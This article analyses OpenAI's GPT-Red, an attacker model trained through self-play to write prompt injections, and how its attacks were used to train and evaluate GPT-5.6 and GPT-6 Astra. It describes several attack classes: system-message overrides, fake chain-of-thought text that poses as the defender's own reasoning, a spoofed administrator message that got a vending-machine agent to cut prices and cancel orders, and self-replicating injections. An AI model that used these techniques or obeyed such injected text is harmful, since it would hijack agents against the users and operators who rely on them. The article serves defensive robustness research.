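GPT-Red's training run teaches an attacker to find attacks and defenders to resist them. Wallace and colleagues call this self-play, although the attacker and defenders are separate models. Both sides start from models that can already reason at length. On each task, the attacker tests drafts on one defender and then submits an attack. The attacker earns a reward if the attack is valid and reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both sides, so the updated attacker faces the updated defenders in the next attacks.

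Testing drafts makes successful attacks more common. Suppose one draft in 20 works reliably and the rest never do. An attacker that submits its first draft succeeds 5% of the time, while one that can test 20 drafts finds a working one 64% of the time. This gives both the attacker and the defender many more successful attacks to learn from.

### Learning opponents compared with frozen ones

Wallace and colleagues studied these dynamics in smaller experiments on IH-Challenge, where the attacker tries to make the defender break a higher-ranked instruction. The attacker started as an internal model without the usual refusals, and the defender as a smaller model from the GPT-5 series.

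The attacker's success rate rose and dipped repeatedly during training. The researchers read the attacks and found that the dips came when the defender learned to resist a strategy, after which the attacker switched to another. Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early, and a more complex attack, the fake chain of thought, appeared later. It imitates the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so the defender treats a decision written by the attacker as its own.

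The researchers also trained defenders against three attackers: a prompted frozen model, the same kind of model with the draft-testing tool, and an attacker that learned through self-play. They tested the defenders on direct injections kept out of training. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

However, both frozen attackers were untrained, so the learning attacker may have helped because it was better at attacking, not because it kept changing. Testing an attacker that was trained first and then frozen would separate these explanations. MAGIC included such an attacker, and the defender that faced it resisted more attacks than the defender that faced a learning attacker, but also refused more harmless requests. This comparison matters here because OpenAI later trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from an attacker that had already finished training.

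Wallace and colleagues also tested for forgetting by saving versions of the attacker and defender during a run, then trying each attacker against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the early ones. If the models had been cycling through the same tricks, some late attackers should have done worse against early defenders. The published result covers one instruction-hierarchy task, so results could differ in other environments.

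Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers became strong against that defender but did worse against others, and were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. The researchers give no figures for this comparison.

### Why one defender was not enough

Updating the defender did not reliably prevent mode collapse either. In preliminary experiments with a single learning defender, the attacker often narrowed to one class of attack. An attacker can keep switching to new attacks as the defender adapts and still use only one kind at a time.

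OpenAI's remedy was to train against many defenders with different weaknesses. Three invented homework helpers show how this changes the incentive. The figures are the success rates of each way of asking for an essay:

| Defender | Story | Claim to be a teacher | Poorly handled language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper A | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Helper B | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Helper C | 5% | 5% | 60% |

An attacker that always tells a story succeeds 90% of the time against Helper A alone, but only 33% of the time when it faces all three helpers equally often. In that mixed setting, an attacker that tests each helper and then uses that helper's weak point succeeds 67% of the time, so the reward favours probing the defender first.

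Wallace and colleagues tested for this behaviour in an early GPT-Red run against nine frozen defenders. They tried the attacks the attacker found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders.

This is reasonable evidence that a population of defenders produces specialised attacks, but it doesn't show that the attacks on any one defender are varied. In the example, the attacker that probes first would also transfer badly, even though it uses only one framing on each helper. Some failures to transfer may also be due to chance. An attack that works half the time will fail half the time on an equally vulnerable defender, so the fair comparison is with a second attempt on the original defender. The defenders were also frozen, so the test doesn't measure the effect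 of updating them.

### The full training run

OpenAI then trained GPT-Red, a copy of GPT-5.5, on all its attack environments. The defenders included OpenAI's most robust models, up to GPT-5.5. The paper describes the defenders both as past models and as learning alongside the attacker, which suggests they started as past models and trained further. OpenAI also mixed in some of its ordinary training tasks to keep GPT-Red honest and good at following instructions.

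The run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. No other attacker in published experiments of this kind started from a model as capable as GPT-5.5, so GPT-Red's results may owe as much to its starting model and the scale of its training as to self-play.

### Comparing GPT-Red with people

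GPT-Red's best-known result comes from scenarios in the 2025 Indirect Prompt Injection Challenge, a large public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in 2026. In these scenarios, people had written attacks on agents that call tools. Wallace and colleagues removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. When OpenAI announced GPT-Red, it reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

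Much of the gap probably comes from feedback, since GPT-5.5 without the draft-testing tool did only about as well as people. GPT-Red's smaller lead over GPT-5.5 with the tool is therefore a better measure of what training added. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

A second test used an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker had to make the agent leak data in ten tasks, which it could attempt in any order, and it could carry lessons from one task to the next. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 each had three runs. They progressed at about the same rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

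GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red's goals were to make Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three against the real agent with a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. An attack can therefore carry over from a close simulation to a live system, but a test on one agent cannot show how often this happens.

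MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that GPT-Red is not good at attacks that need several exchanges, which people manage easily, or at attacks that use images. Wallace and colleagues say it had less training on both, and on jailbreaks. OpenAI partly makes up for this by giving GPT-Red attacks that people have found and asking it for variations. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that it would help to know where human testing is most needed.

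A team outside OpenAI also found an attack very similar to GPT-Red's fake chain of thought at about the same time. It formed part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version first. Since the outside team did not have a trained attacker, training one may give a developer only a short head start in finding such attacks.

### Training GPT-5.6 on a finished attacker's work

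GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders that learned alongside GPT-Red. OpenAI finished training the attacker, used it to write prompt injections, and included those in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. The two schedules differ in several ways:

| | GPT-Red's own training | GPT-5.6's training |
|---|---|---|
| Models that learn | The attacker and its defenders | GPT-5.6 |
| Source of the attacks | The latest version of the attacker | The finished GPT-Red |
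| When the defender learns to resist a trick | The attacker looks for another | The attacker's parameters stay the same |
| Use of the result | OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 |

An attacker that has finished training is easier to manage than one that learns alongside the model it attacks. AdvGame's rewards fluctuated widely when its two models learned together through GRPO, and a developer has good reason to avoid that instability when training a model it intends to release. The developer can also check attacks written in advance, sort them by strength, and divide them between training and testing.

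Because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its released models, GPT-5.6 earns rewards for resisting attacks and never for writing them. The separation also keeps GPT-Red's attack skills away from people who would misuse them. Shared-weight self-play, by contrast, trains those skills into the same model that later answers users.

The main drawback is that the attacks may lag behind the new model. GPT-Red learned the weaknesses of models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 may have others. GPT-5.6 also learns less from the attacks as it improves, because fewer of them succeed. Continued training would push the attacker to change its approach at that point, but an attacker whose training has ended can only search harder with the skills it already has.

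OpenAI plans to make up for the lag with each release. A more robust model becomes a harder opponent for the next attacker, whose attacks help train the following model. Over several releases, this amounts to rounds of patching, each with a large self-play run.

Self-replicating injections, which make an agent copy them into its own emails or files, show how long a round can take. Cross dates their discovery to 27 June 2026. According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site CBINEWS, OpenAI discovered them during the adversarial training of GPT-5.6 but mentions only future models as having been trained on them.

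The experiments also depended on a goal set by OpenAI's researchers, who added to GPT-Red's usual goals the requirement that the defender repeat the injection where others could read it. In the email and file examples, attacker and defender were both based on GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5, working in Codex, produced a multi-step attack through the messaging service Slack. Cross notes that the published examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents passing it on.

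### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of attack out of GPT-5.6's training. For one test, they measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out the whole area of agentic coding and one dataset from each broad area, such as web search.

| Test | What GPT-5.6 had not trained on | Result |
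|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | Harder attacks, new tasks or a new area | Resisted over 50% in every test and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the 2025 challenge | The scenarios | ASR below 4%, averaged over attempts |
| Human attacks from the same challenge | Attacks by people | Resisted all, after correction of one grading error |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | The specific attacks | Failed on 0.05% |
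| Fake chains of thought | The specific attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The split by strength uses training and test attacks from the same attacker, so it tests harder attacks but not necessarily different ones. It still rules out simple memorisation. Agentic coding is a stricter test of breadth, because GPT-5.6 was trained on no injections from that area.

In the 2025 challenge, GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.6, so its low success rate is stronger evidence of robustness than a low rate on stored attacks would be. But GPT-Red's training had ended before it was used against GPT-5.6. *Active Attacks* found that defenders that appeared nearly safe against the attacker used in their training were much more vulnerable to a different one. Training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and repeating the test would show how much of the improvement remains.

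Success rates also depend on which attacks the testers choose. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time against GPT-5.6. The 23% figure is several hundred times the rate for direct injections in general. Choosing attacks because they beat an older model also exaggerates the improvement, since some of them exploit quirks that any new model might lack.

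Success rates also differ widely between direct and indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the average success rate of indirect attacks as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for the Terra version and 2.94% for Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that even a rate near 3.8% lets many attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

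### What the results leave open

No published results compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 became more robust during training, but it was learning many other things at the same time. Comparisons with earlier models don't isolate the cause either. The paper dates the first use of GPT-Red's precursors to GPT-5.2, while the announcement dates it to GPT-5.3. The chart of falling success rates in the 2025 challenge starts with GPT-5.3, so on either account it includes no model from before that first use. GPT-5.1 does predate it and provides a baseline for direct injections, but it differs from GPT-5.6 in much more than robustness training.

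OpenAI also tested general capabilities and over-refusal. It reports that capabilities were unaffected and concludes that the model had not become safer by refusing legitimate requests. The announcement includes no scores, so readers cannot check for a small loss. Such a loss is less likely because a defender that abandons the user's task during training gets no reward.

Evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied comes mainly from reading them. Wallace and colleagues found strong diversity, even among attempts in the same environment, but published no count of strategies. They say that examples or brief guidance can steer the attacker to other strategies. They printed eight randomly chosen attacks on agents, and at least three contain text written to look like the defender's own reasoning.

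Wallace and colleagues' test sets also suggest some narrowing. Three sets of direct injections come from attackers that each specialised, one in fake chains of thought, one in overriding system messages and one in ambiguous edge cases. The paper does not say whether this specialisation was intended. Pooling attacks from several runs gives a varied test, as it did in *Active Attacks*, but it does not show that any single attacker produces varied attacks.

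### GPT-6 Astra and an outside test

OpenAI continued the approach with its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, and that resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. The success rate of indirect attacks therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about 18-fold.

The card also covers jailbreaks, which GPT-Red had trained on less. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. Another test used held-out attackers that adapt over several turns and are quite different from the ones in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. This is stronger evidence than a test against the training attacker, though OpenAI built all the attackers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra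 was retested on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which would show whether it had become vulnerable again to attacks patched earlier.

The most useful check comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. The check used 1,810 attacks selected from the company's 2026 competitions in coding, computer use and tool use. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

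That is roughly a threefold improvement, compared with 18-fold in OpenAI's own test. The different ways of counting explain little of the gap. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to a success rate of about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a ratio of 3.5. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models on attacks similar to those in its own test. The effect of training could be even smaller than Gray Swan's figures suggest, because OpenAI says the Astra checkpoint in this test had its safeguards enabled but does not say the same of Sol. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside OpenAI, but OpenAI took part in the evaluation and published the results.

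### Practice at Google and Anthropic

Other developers also train production models on attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for resisting attacks collected from people, prompted language models or real use. They argue that these sets of attacks are too small, so models overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

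GPT-Red's researchers also cite Google's 2025 work on defending Gemini against indirect prompt injections, to which two of them, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr, contributed. They group it with earlier methods that either prompted an attacker without training it or trained one on narrow goals in a few environments. Both descriptions come from a competitor and concern models from 2025. The Decoder likens GPT-5.6's remaining vulnerability to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but cites no test run on both models.
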